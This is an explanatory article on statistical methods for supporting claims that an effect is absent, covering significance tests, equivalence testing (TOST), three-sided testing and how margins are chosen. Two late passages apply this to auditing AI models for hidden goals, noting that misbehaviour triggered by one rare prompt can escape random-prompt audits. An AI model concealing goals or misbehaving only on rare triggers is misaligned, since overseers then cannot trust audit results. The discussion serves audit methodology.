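# Statistical methods for supporting claims that an effect or mechanism is absent

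## Why a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent

Scientists often want to show that a drug has no effect on a disease, or that a suspected mechanism plays no part in a process. But researchers use the significance test, the most common tool of statistical inference, to show that an effect exists. When the test fails to show one, many write that there is no effect. Statisticians have objected to that step since the 1930s. They have also developed methods that do support a claim of absence, though the claim is usually that any effect is smaller than some stated size, not that it is exactly zero.

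### One difference, measured twice

Suppose a researcher treats 100 people, leaves another 100 untreated, and measures the same outcome in both groups. The treated group scores 0.05 standard deviations higher on average. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from their average. A difference measured in standard deviations is one kind of effect size, or measure of how large an effect is. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so 0.05 is tiny.

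A different sample of 200 people would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. For two groups of *n* people each, it is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations, or 0.141 here. The test is an attempt to reject the null hypothesis, which is usually that the effect is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. Here p is about 0.72. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is far from significant.

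Suppose the researcher had found the same difference with only 20 people per group. The standard error would rise to 0.316 and p to about 0.88. If a high p-value were evidence of no effect, the smaller study would be better evidence of no effect than the larger one.

The confidence interval shows why that reading is wrong. Zero is only one of the effect sizes that a researcher can test. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe the interval as the effect sizes that remain after testing every possible one and discarding those that the data reject. Over many studies, 90% of the 90% intervals will contain the true effect if all the assumptions hold. The 90% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.28 with 100 people per group, and from about −0.48 to 0.58 with 20 per group. The smaller study therefore does not rule out a medium-sized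 benefit or a nearly medium-sized harm.

| | 100 per group | 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| p-value for a true difference of 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| p-value for a true difference of 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.18 to 0.28 | −0.48 to 0.58 |
| Power if the true difference is 0.5 | 94% | 34% |

The last row of the table concerns mistakes. A researcher who rejects a true null hypothesis makes a type I error, or false positive. The 0.05 threshold holds the rate of these errors to 5% when there is no effect. A researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis when an effect exists makes a type II error. Power is the probability that a test gives the result the researcher is looking for, here a significant difference, if an effect of a stated size is real. The design with 100 people per group has 94% power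 for a difference of 0.5 but only 29% for a difference of 0.2, so it would miss the smaller effect about seven times in ten.

### Why the test works in one direction only

The geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher explained the asymmetry in 1935 with an experiment on tea. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them into the two sets of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a taster with no such ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting everything right. Fisher (1956) points out in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* that this calculation is possible only because the null hypothesis is exact. The hypothesis that she has some ability does not give a probability, because it does not specify how much ability she has.

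If the lady gets three cups of each kind right and one of each wrong, the result is not significant, because a guesser would do at least that well 24% of the time (17 chances in 70). Yet a taster whose ability is real but imperfect would often get the same score. With twelve cups, one mistake of each kind would still give a significant result, because a guesser would do at least that well only 4% of the time (37 chances in 924). The lady's ability is the same in both experiments, and only the sensitivity of the test has changed. This is why Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

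The same point came up that year in letters to *Nature*, which Inman (1994) reprints in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*. Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a fisheries scientist, complained that British researchers treated one test as proof that a hypothesis was false if it failed and true if it passed. Fisher agreed that passing a test does not prove a hypothesis true. Karl Pearson, who had invented the test, also agreed, and said that in small samples it could not distinguish a bell-shaped distribution from a flat one. He thought that doing so took more than 100 observations, so a researcher with 50 could "confirm" either shape.

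A less precise study is therefore more likely to miss a real effect. If the true difference in the running example were 0.5, a study with 100 people per group would miss it 6% of the time, one with 20 per group 66% of the time, and one with five per group about 89% of the time. This is a problem when researchers count a non-significant result as a success. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, counted the repetition of a null result as successful if both the original and the new result were non-significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, object that a team can virtually always meet that standard by making its new study small enough.

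Differences in precision can also make identical estimates look like conflicting results. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3, with standard errors of 1 and 2. The p-values are 0.003 and 0.13, so a reader who looks only at significance will conclude that the treatment worked in one trial and did nothing in the other. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Lakens, 2016) identifies the same mistake in a common sentence in psychology papers, which reports an effect in the experimental condition and "no effect" in the control condition based on two separate p-values.

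### What the mistake has cost

The standard statement of this problem in medicine is Altman and Bland's one-page note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, because the word implies that the trial has shown the treatments to be equal, when usually it has only failed to show that they differ. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79. Only 30% of the trials had enough patients to give 90% power to detect even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

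One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. But a test at the 5% level also gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely whether that difference was real or there was none, so it was almost no evidence for either. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

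Treating non-significant results as evidence of no effect can cause harm, as it did with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Only five of 24 randomised trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack found a significant reduction in deaths, so a reader who counted significant results would have concluded that the treatment did not work. When reviewers combined the trials, mortality was 22% lower with treatment. Altman and Bland attribute a long delay in recognising the drug's value to the non-significant results. Several weak results can together provide strong evidence of an effect. Greenland and colleagues calculate that five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 give a combined p-value of about 0.01.

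Researchers still present non-significant results as showing that an effect is absent, despite thirty years of warnings. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding presented it as the absence of an effect, and that 58% made the claim about people in general rather than just the participants. About 5% discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The practice is clearly common, but 81% is probably an overestimate. The coders chose the most revealing statement in each article, counted soft wording such as "the groups were similar", and at first disagreed on about one statement in five.

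Murphy and colleagues found no significant change over the period, but this does not show that the error stayed equally common. The odds of the error in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so it may have become much less common or somewhat more common. The confusion is not limited to psychologists. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of these statistics in every group, including people who teach them.

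### Three claims that share one phrase

One problem is that "no effect" can mean three different things. It can mean "we found no evidence of an effect", which describes the result of a search. That is true of both studies in the running example, and would also be true of a study of two people. It can also mean "any effect is smaller than X" or "there is no effect at all".

The claim that any effect is smaller than X is a bounded absence claim, which specifies a size and applies to a particular measure, population and method. Data can support it because the researcher can take an effect of size X as the hypothesis to reject, and significance tests can reject hypotheses. With 100 people per group, the researcher can reject every true difference of 0.3 or more in either direction, since the whole 90% interval lies inside those limits (a check equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level).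 With 20 per group, the best available claim in round numbers is that the difference is smaller than 0.6, which is legitimate but of little use to anyone who cares about medium-sized effects. Neither study can exclude a small benefit of 0.2.

An unbounded claim of "no effect" does not state what size of effect has been ruled out, so a reader cannot tell which of these studies it is based on. Tan (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Nothing* that such a claim still contains a hidden threshold. Anyone who calls an effect absent because the confidence interval includes zero is also treating every other value in the interval as negligible, however wide the interval is. For the study with 20 people per group, that means treating an effect of 0.58 as negligible.

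Tan also shows that data can rule out a meaningful effect in one direction but not the other. In his illustration, a one-step rise in a company's rating is associated with a change of 0.008 in a measure of its performance, with a standard error of 0.013, and changes of 0.02 or more in either direction matter. The 95% interval runs from −0.018 to 0.034. It excludes a harm large enough to matter but not a benefit that large, and reporting "no effect" would hide both facts.

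Greenland and colleagues warn against saying that the data alone have refuted every effect outside a confidence interval, because the interval also depends on assumptions about how the researchers sampled, measured and chose what to report. If the outcome measure cannot detect the effect in question, a narrow interval around zero shows only that the measure changed little.

Auditors of AI models must also decide what they can claim when they search a model's internal computations for a hidden goal and find nothing. For example, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that a geometric feature predicted by one theory of misbehaviour is absent from a language model. Nadaf supports this by showing that the same measurement detects the feature in a test case built to contain it.

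### Exactly zero

The claim that there is no effect at all is harder to support, because sampling error makes it impossible to distinguish a zero effect from a very small one. In the study with 100 people per group, a true difference of 0.10 fits the data exactly as well as a true difference of zero, since each lies 0.05 from the estimate. More data narrow the interval but never reduce it to a single value. To shrink the 90% interval to 0.01 on either side of the estimate, the researcher would need about 54,000 people per group. Even if the estimate were then zero, a true effect of 0.005 would still be inside the interval.

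Some methodologists think this limitation matters little, because effects are hardly ever exactly zero. Murphy and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey on any two treatments: "They are always different—for some decimal place". This is plausible for averages of human behaviour, which have many small causes, but less so where a cause has no way to act, as when someone guesses the order of shuffled cards that nobody has seen.

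Bayesian statisticians argue that data can support an effect of exactly zero. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible effect sizes, and update it with the data. If the prior spreads smoothly over a range, exact zero has no probability at the start, and no data can give it any. But in 1939, in a passage that Quotable Math's *On Hypotheses (Null hypothesis)* (2021) reproduces, Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half of the prior probability on the null value and spreading the other half over the remaining possibilities. An estimate close to zero then makes exact zero more probable than before, because much of the alternative's probability was on large effects that did not appear. On this view, Fisher's rule describes a defect of his method, and a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You*, says scientists should find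 the rule shocking.

The two camps can agree on the arithmetic but differ over whether exact zero deserves some prior probability, which has to come from theory or earlier knowledge rather than the new data. The result also depends on the alternative hypothesis, because such comparisons rank only the hypotheses that the researcher includes, as Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. In the running example, the data from 200 people favour exact zero over an alternative that allows large effects, but they favour neither hypothesis when the alternative is a nonzero difference within 0.01 of zero.

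## Equivalence tests

An equivalence test is a significance test in which the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the claim that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher has to state in advance how large an effect would matter. A small or noisy study makes the claim harder to support.

### Origins in drug regulation

In 1954 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann distinguished statistical significance from "material" significance and devised tests for hypotheses that hold only approximately (Hait 2026, *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*). But their null hypothesis was still that the effect is negligible (Brown, Hwang and Munk 1997, *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*). Their tests could therefore show that a difference was material but not that it was immaterial.

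The need for the reverse test arose with generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredient as a branded drug whose patent has expired. Before selling a generic, a manufacturer has to show that it is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers about the same amount of the ingredient to the body. A common design gives volunteers both drugs at different times and measures the concentration in their blood. Manufacturers have a strong interest in finding bioequivalence, since Brown and colleagues put the cost of developing a bioequivalent drug at 1% or less of the cost of a new one. If a non-significant difference were enough for approval, a manufacturer could improve its chances by running a small, careless study.

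Regulators instead adopted two one-sided tests (TOST), a procedure developed by W. J. Westlake and D. J. Schuirmann. Schuirmann's 1987 paper is the standard one on the procedure. American and European regulators require evidence that the ratio of the two drugs' averages lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Because 0.8 is 1 divided by 1.25, these limits are symmetric around zero on a logarithmic scale, at −0.223 and 0.223.

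### The test step by step

In the running example with 100 people per group, the observed difference is 0.05 standard deviations and the standard error is 0.141. The researcher first sets an equivalence margin *m*, here 0.3 standard deviations, based on the smallest effect that would matter for the question asked (the smallest effect size of interest, or SESOI).

The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, |effect| ≥ *m*. It has two parts: the difference is −0.3 or lower, or it is 0.3 or higher. The researcher tests each part with its own t statistic, which is the distance from the limit to the observed difference *d* in standard errors (SE):

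- Lower limit: (*d* + *m*) / SE = (0.05 + 0.3) / 0.141 = 2.47, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.007.
- Upper limit: (*d* − *m*) / SE = (0.05 − 0.3) / 0.141 = −1.77, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.039.

Each part of the null hypothesis covers many values, but the researcher only has to test the limit. If the data are too low to fit a true difference of 0.3, they fit 0.4 or 0.5 even worse. Claiming equivalence requires rejecting both parts, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two, about 0.04. At the 5% level, the researcher can therefore say that any difference is smaller than 0.3 in either direction. With 20 people per group, the same observed difference gives a p-value of about 0.22, which is too high to claim equivalence.

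The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It runs from about *d* − 1.65 × SE to *d* + 1.65 × SE. The upper test rejects when the upper end is below *m*, and the lower test rejects when the lower end is above −*m*, so TOST passes exactly when the whole interval lies between the limits. Here the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28, which is within them. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. The 95% interval, from −0.23 to 0.33, does not fit within the limits, but requiring it to fit would hold each test to a 2.5% error rate.

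TOST uses two tests but doesn't need the smaller p-values that researchers usually demand to offset the extra risk of a false positive from multiple tests. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains that at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, since a difference cannot be both above 0.3 and below −0.3, and only the rejection of a true hypothesis is a false positive. Suppose the true difference is exactly 0.3. The upper test will wrongly reject 5% of the time. Because the researcher can claim equivalence only if the lower test also rejects, the error rate can only be reduced, and it is about 4.5% with 100 people per group. A correction is necessary when any one of several rejections would be enough for the claim, as when a researcher tests twenty outcomes and reports whichever is significant.

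### When the margin is too narrow for the data

With a margin of 0.2, the same data fail the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.145. No observed difference could have passed, because the 90% interval is 0.47 wide whatever the estimate, and the equivalence limits are only 0.4 apart. Even an observed difference of zero would give a p-value of 0.08, and it would take about 137 people per group for it to pass. The researcher could have worked this out before recruiting anyone.

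TOST can pass only if the ratio of the margin to the standard error is above about 1.65. Hait calls this ratio λ and uses it to study which margins a given amount of data can resolve. For two groups of *n* people and a margin of *m*, λ = *m*√(*n*/2), so halving the margin requires four times as many people to keep λ the same. With 100 people per group, λ is 2.1 for a margin of 0.3 and 1.4 for a margin of 0.2, so TOST can pass only with the wider margin.

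This floor of 1.65 applies only to TOST, and another method might have a lower one. Hait therefore derives a limit that applies to every method of sorting effects into negligible and meaningful. No method can tell an effect just below the margin from one just above it, so he leaves a gap between the two classes. Negligible effects are at most (1 − ε) times the margin, and meaningful effects are at least (1 + ε) times it. If the margin is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, the task is to tell effects of 0.1 or less from effects of 0.3 or more.

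He scores a method by adding its two worst error rates: the highest probability of calling a negligible effect meaningful, and the highest probability of calling a meaningful effect negligible. A method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer scores 1. If λ approaches a value κ as the data accumulate, the best achievable score (the "minimax" score, because it minimises the maximum error) is in the limit at least

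2{1 − Φ(εκ)},

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The proof considers only two effects, one at each edge of the gap, which lie 2εκ standard errors apart. Each effect produces a bell curve of estimates, and the best way to tell the two curves apart is to draw a line halfway between them. A share 1 − Φ(εκ) of each curve then falls on the wrong side of the line. A method that must also handle all other effect sizes cannot do better.

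For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, the limit applies at every sample size. The table shows what it implies for versions of the running example when ε is 0.5.

| People per group | Margin | λ | Observed differences that pass TOST | Lower limit on the sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.63 | none | 75% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.41 | none | 48% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.12 | below 0.066 | 29% |
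| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4.47 | below 0.126 | 2.5% |

With 100 people per group and a margin of 0.2, the problem is mostly the data rather than TOST. Hait's exact formula for the normal case gives a best achievable sum of 49%, about halfway between perfect sorting and ignoring the data. The third row also shows that the running example passed only narrowly. An observed difference of 0.07 would have failed, and a study of this size would pass only a little over a third of the time even if the true difference were exactly zero.

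Hait distinguishes three regimes, according to what happens to λ as the data accumulate:

- If λ shrinks towards zero, the limit rises to 1, and no method does better than ignoring the data. An effect can then be many times larger than the margin and still look the same as zero.
- If λ settles at some positive value, the data carry some information, but the error rates never fall to zero.
- If λ grows without limit, the error rates can fall to zero, provided the estimate is reliable across the whole range of possible effects. Hait confirms this condition for normal data and for yes-or-no outcomes.

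A fixed margin belongs to the last regime, so enough data will show whether an effect lies within the margin, unless it is right at the margin. The other regimes arise when researchers tighten the margin as their sample grows. The dividing line is a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as the standard error. These results apply to a single quantity estimated from independent observations, with a margin set beforehand.

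When the limits are not symmetric, the total width of the range can be misleading, so Hait recommends measuring the distance to each limit separately. Suppose a harm of 0.05 would matter but a benefit would matter only from 1.0 upwards. With 100 people per group, the range from −0.05 to 1.0 is more than seven standard errors wide. But if the true difference is zero, TOST will pass less than 10% of the time, because zero is only a third of a standard error from the lower limit.

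### A more powerful test for small samples

Brown and colleagues criticise TOST because its probability of passing falls to zero as the noise in the data increases, even for identical drugs. A test at the 5% level should pass at least 5% of the time when two drugs are equivalent, since declaring equivalence at random 5% of the time would do as well.

One test more powerful than TOST is the optimal test, which Campbell and Gustafson (2021) describe in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*. The researcher supposes that the true difference is exactly *m* and works out how the absolute observed difference would be distributed across repeated studies. It follows a folded normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on *m* with its negative part folded onto the positive side. The researcher declares equivalence if the absolute observed difference falls within the lowest 5% of that distribution. Unlike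 with TOST, the researcher can declare equivalence with this test however narrow the margin is.

With 100 people per group and a margin of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.024. The running example's difference of 0.05 still fails, but smaller differences could pass. A study would pass about 13% of the time if the true difference were zero and 5% of the time if it were 0.2. A pass is therefore weak evidence, because it is less than three times as likely with no effect as with an effect at the margin. With a margin of 0.3, the cutoff is about 0.073, compared with 0.066 for TOST, and in large samples the two tests are practically identical.

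Brown and colleagues constructed a test with similar advantages. In one bioequivalence dataset that Westlake had published, the standard error was 0.46 times the margin under the 1.25 limit and 0.56 times the margin under an earlier limit of 1.2. When the standard error is about 0.56 times the margin and the drugs are identical, their test has almost twice the power of TOST. The advantage becomes negligible once the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin, or once the power is above 80%. The new tests therefore help most when a study turns out noisier than its designers expected.

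When Hwang presented an early version at a statistics meeting in 1993, critics objected that any observed difference could count as equivalence if the data were noisy enough. The folded-normal test has the same peculiarity. If the standard deviation is known and the margin is 0.2, the observed difference must be below 0.024 to pass with 100 people per group, but only below 0.042 with five. A difference of 0.03 would fail in the larger study and pass in the smaller one. The smaller study would pass 5.3% of the time if the true difference were zero and 5.0% if it were 0.2, so a pass would be almost no evidence of equivalence.

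Brown and his co-authors found no fundamental argument against such behaviour and were not convinced that it is a defect. For readers who dislike it, they offer a truncated version in which less noise can never turn a pass into a failure. Their test keeps its nominal error rate, but someone who wants to show that an effect is absent needs a pass to be informative as well as rarely wrong. For that purpose, TOST has the advantage that it cannot pass when the data are very noisy.

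### Margins that depend on the data

Many researchers state the margin in standard deviations because their outcome has no natural unit. According to Campbell and Gustafson, the psychologist Daniël Lakens suggested in 2017 that researchers could use the standard deviation observed in the study. Campbell and Gustafson reply that this makes the test invalid, because a null hypothesis cannot depend on the data used to test it.

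If the margin is set at 0.3 observed standard deviations, a sample with a standard deviation of 10 points gives a margin of 3 points. Another sample from the same population might have a standard deviation of 11 points, which gives a margin of 3.3. The two studies then test different hypotheses, which the researcher knows only after collecting the data, and the 5% error rate does not apply to either test.

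With 100 people per group, the observed standard deviation typically differs from the true one by about 5%, and with 20 per group by about 11%. This error will rarely matter when the interval lies well inside the limits, but it can change the result in a close case such as the running example. The simplest remedy is to set the margin in the original units, such as points, days or millimetres of mercury. A researcher can also take the standard deviation from an earlier, much larger sample and treat it as known.

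### Three-sided testing

When TOST is not significant, the effect may be large, or the data may be too imprecise to tell. Some researchers therefore add the ordinary test against zero. If only TOST is significant, they call the effect negligible, and if only the ordinary test is, they call it meaningful. If both are, the effect is real but too small to matter. If neither is, the result is inconclusive.

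Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, object to the label "meaningful". An effect that differs from zero, and that the researcher has not shown to be small, may still be small. To call it meaningful, the researcher has to reject every value inside the margin. They recommend three-sided testing, which the statisticians Jelle Goeman, Aldo Solari and Theo Stijnen introduced in 2010. It tests whether the effect is below the lower limit, between the limits or above the upper limit, and has four possible results:

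- **Negligible:** the whole 90% interval lies between the limits, as in TOST.
- **Meaningful and negative:** the whole 95% interval lies below the lower limit.
- **Meaningful and positive:** the whole 95% interval lies above the upper limit.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

Claims of a meaningful effect use the wider interval because, when the true effect is negligible, a researcher could wrongly make such a claim in either direction. Each direction therefore gets half of the 5% error rate. The claim of a negligible effect still uses the 90% interval, so testing for meaningful effects as well does not reduce the power to show equivalence.

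In their example, a company tests a sales tactic in some of its branches. The company decides that a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales does not matter. The estimated change has a standard error of $3,000. The first four rows of the table show their cases, and the last row adds a more precise study.

| Estimated change (standard error) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result |
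|---|---|---|---|
| +18,000 (3,000) | 13,065 to 22,935 | 12,120 to 23,880 | Meaningful and positive |
| +4,500 (3,000) | −435 to 9,435 | −1,380 to 10,380 | Negligible |
| −7,500 (3,000) | −12,435 to −2,565 | −13,380 to −1,620 | Inconclusive |
| −15,500 (3,000) | −20,435 to −10,565 | −21,380 to −9,620 | Inconclusive |
| +4,500 (1,000) | 2,855 to 6,145 | 2,540 to 6,460 | Negligible, but not zero |

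The ordinary test is a poor guide to importance. The estimate of −7,500 differs significantly from zero and fails TOST, so it counts as meaningful under the older scheme, although the true loss could easily be $3,000. The company would do better to collect more data, as Isager and Fitzgerald advise, but testing repeatedly as data accumulate raises the error rate unless the analysis adjusts for it.

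The last row covers results that are significant in both the ordinary test and TOST. The two results are compatible, because the ordinary test rejects an effect of exactly zero and TOST rejects effects at least as large as the margin. Three-sided testing can give this combination only if the researcher adds a test against zero, which Isager and Fitzgerald regard as optional when the margin has a strong justification. The margin must also be more than about 3.6 standard errors, since the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero and 1.65 from the limit. Hait shows that for any fixed effect that is smaller than the margin but not zero, the probability of getting both results approaches 100% as the sample grows.

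### Claims about every case

TOST sets limits on a single number, usually an average. An average difference of less than 0.3 is compatible with a large effect in a few people. Researchers sometimes want to rule that out too, but *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan et al., 2025) proves that no valid test can do so without further assumptions.

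They consider researchers who have estimated a drug's effect from the records of patients who did or did not take it. The estimate varies with the patient's characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and it may be wrong because the two groups differed in ways nobody recorded. The researchers run a randomised trial to show that the error in this estimate stays within stated bounds for practically every kind of patient. As in TOST, the null hypothesis is that the error is too large, which here means outside the bounds for some group of patients, however small. The theorem is that any test that wrongly confirms the bounds at most 5% of the time will also correctly confirm them at most 5% of the time, so it has no more power than a test that ignores the data and confirms the bounds at random 5% of the time.

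The proof adds a narrow spike to the unknown function:

1. Start with a population in which the error does stay within the bounds, and pick a range of characteristics so narrow that almost no patient falls into it.
2. Replace one patient in a million with a patient from that range for whom the drug has the largest possible effect. If the range was rare enough to begin with, nearly everyone in it is now a replacement, so the error there breaks the bounds.
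3. A trial with 1,000 participants has at most a 0.1% chance of including a replacement. If it includes none, its data look exactly like data from the original population.
4. A valid test confirms the bounds in at most 5% of trials on the altered population. It can therefore confirm them in at most 5.1% of trials on the original population, where they are true.
5. The replacements can be as rare as one likes, so the extra 0.1% can be made as small as one likes.

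The theorem assumes that the characteristics vary continuously, so a range of values can be arbitrarily rare. It also assumes that outcomes have a known maximum size, that the bounds are tighter than this maximum already implies, and that researchers know each patient's chance of receiving the drug in the trial. Above all, it does not limit how abruptly the effect can change between similar patients.

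A trial can still refute the claim, for example by finding a large error across a broad group of patients, although every such test will miss some narrow spikes. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a trial can put a lower bound on the size of a hidden bias, but that an upper bound requires further assumptions.

Assuming smoothness removes the obstacle. If the error can change by at most 0.01 for each year of age, then a measurement at age 50 also limits the error at 49 and 51 and rules out a spike between them. Fawkes and colleagues make a more flexible smoothness assumption, that the unknown function comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that here favours smooth ones. They derive a band that, with high probability, contains the true effect for every patient at once.

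The smoothness assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject, because a trial cannot rule out the spikes. Intervals from such a model can also be too narrow even when the assumption holds. In one set of simulations that met it, with ten characteristics and 1,000 trial participants, the method's ordinary 95% intervals (not the wider band from the theorem) contained the true effect only about 79% of the time.

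The theorem is about treatment effects, but the same difficulty affects anyone who wants to claim that a system stays within limits on every possible input. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because prompts do not vary continuously, but a weaker version of the argument does. Suppose auditors draw *N* prompts at random, and one particular prompt has a probability *p* of turning up in each draw. The chance that they draw it at all is at most *Np*, and unless they do, a model that misbehaves only on that prompt will produce the same data as one that never misbehaves. A valid test at the 5% level therefore has a probability of at most 5% plus *Np* of confirming that a model behaves well on every prompt, even if it does. With a million draws and a *p* of one in a billion, that limit is 5.1%.

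Even if auditors choose prompts deliberately instead of at random, they learn nothing about an untested prompt without an assumption linking it to the tested ones. Smoothness, the assumption that similar prompts get similar answers, is doubtful here because changing one word can change a model's answer completely. A claim about the model's average behaviour, or about the share of prompts on which it misbehaves, avoids the problem because it concerns a single number.

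## How the smallest effect size of interest is chosen

The running example with 100 people per group passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 but failed with a margin of 0.2. Any study can pass if its margin is wide enough, so an equivalence claim means little unless the margin is based on a defensible smallest effect size of interest (SESOI).

Regulators may not accept the margin that investigators choose. Two large trials compared ximelagatran, a blood thinner, with the older drug warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The investigators decided in advance that ximelagatran would count as no worse if it raised the rate of strokes and related clots by less than 2 percentage points. Both trials met that standard, and commentators hailed a breakthrough. But as Campbell and Gustafson (2021) recount in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, advisers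 to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for this reason and partly over concerns about liver damage.

### Margins based on practical importance

For generic drugs, regulators set a margin of 80% to 125% that every manufacturer has to meet, so none can pick a margin that suits its own data. This margin is still a convention, and it does not apply to other questions, since a 20% difference may be harmless in blood concentration but would not be in deaths.

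When the outcome is something people feel, researchers can find out how large a change people notice. Anvari and Lakens (2021) did this for mood in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*. They asked 775 people to rate ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5, and again a few days later. The second time, participants also said whether they felt much less, a little less, the same, a little more or much more positive than before, and likewise for negative emotions. This answer is the "anchor" used to interpret changes in the ratings. The researchers then calculated the average change in ratings among people who gave each answer. The table shows the results for positive emotions.

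| Answer | People | Average change | Change relative to "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less positive | 23 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| A little less positive | 160 | −0.58 | −0.39 |
| The same | 264 | −0.18 | 0 |
| A little more positive | 281 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Much more positive | 47 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

People who said they felt the same still gave lower ratings the second time, which often happens when people repeat a questionnaire. Anvari and Lakens therefore compared the other groups' changes in ratings with this group's. Combining changes in both directions, they estimate that a noticeable change is about 0.31 points for positive emotions and 0.25 for negative ones.

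These figures are averages, not thresholds. Many people reported feeling a little different after a smaller change, and some people's ratings moved in the opposite direction to their answer. The anchor is also imperfect. Answers about change should depend as much on the earlier mood as on the current one, but for positive emotions they correlated at 0.37 with the second rating and almost not at all with the first. Some participants may have reported how they felt that day rather than how much they had changed. Anvari and Lakens advise researchers to repeat the procedure for their own measure and population instead of using these numbers.

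Researchers can also weigh costs against benefits. For an intervention such as a teaching programme, they can ask how much of an existing gap in performance it closes, and what other programmes would achieve for the same money. The people affected may weigh costs and benefits differently. A trial of two drugs for an eye disease, bevacizumab and the far more expensive ranibizumab, allowed a difference of five letters on an eye chart. Campbell and Gustafson report that some critics thought this margin too generous before the results were out, while many doctors had switched to the cheaper drug without waiting for the trial. A patient who pays nothing for either drug might reasonably want a narrower margin than an insurer.

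Serious consequences can justify a very small SESOI. Otgaar, Riesthuis and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest*, argue that a difference of a single detail matters in research on alcohol and eyewitness memory, especially if the detail is wrong. Such arguments depend on what happens outside the study. Anvari and colleagues (2022), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, therefore ask researchers to state which mechanisms would amplify or counteract an effect, so that others can check the reasoning.

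### Margins based on theory or earlier studies

Some theories predict how large an effect should be, and that prediction can serve as the smallest effect size of interest. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, and a calculation from Newton's theory gives about half that, 0.87. Astronomers who wanted to show in 1919 that the Sun does not bend light would have had to rule out a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds, the smaller of the two predictions. Theories in the social sciences seldom provide such a number because, as Riesthuis, Mangiulli and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest*, they usually predict only that an effect exists.

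If the question is whether an earlier finding holds up, the earlier study can supply the margin. Simonsohn (2015), in *Small Telescopes*, sets the margin at the effect that would have given the original study 33% power. If a replication shows that any effect is smaller than this, the original study was too small to detect it reliably, and its result was not evidence of an effect, even if some effect exists.

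An original study with 20 people per group has 33% power to detect a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations. If a replication with 100 people per group finds a difference of 0.05, its 90% confidence interval ends at 0.28, so researchers can reject an effect as large as 0.49. They could not do so if the replication had only 20 people per group, because the interval would end at 0.58. Simonsohn's rule of thumb is to use 2.5 times the original sample. Here that means 50 people per group, which gives about a 79% chance of rejecting 0.49 if the true effect is zero.

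The original study's estimate would be a worse margin, because published estimates tend to be too high. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn calculates that even if every original study had 80% power, one in five replications with sample sizes chosen to detect the published effect with 80% power would actually have less than 50%.

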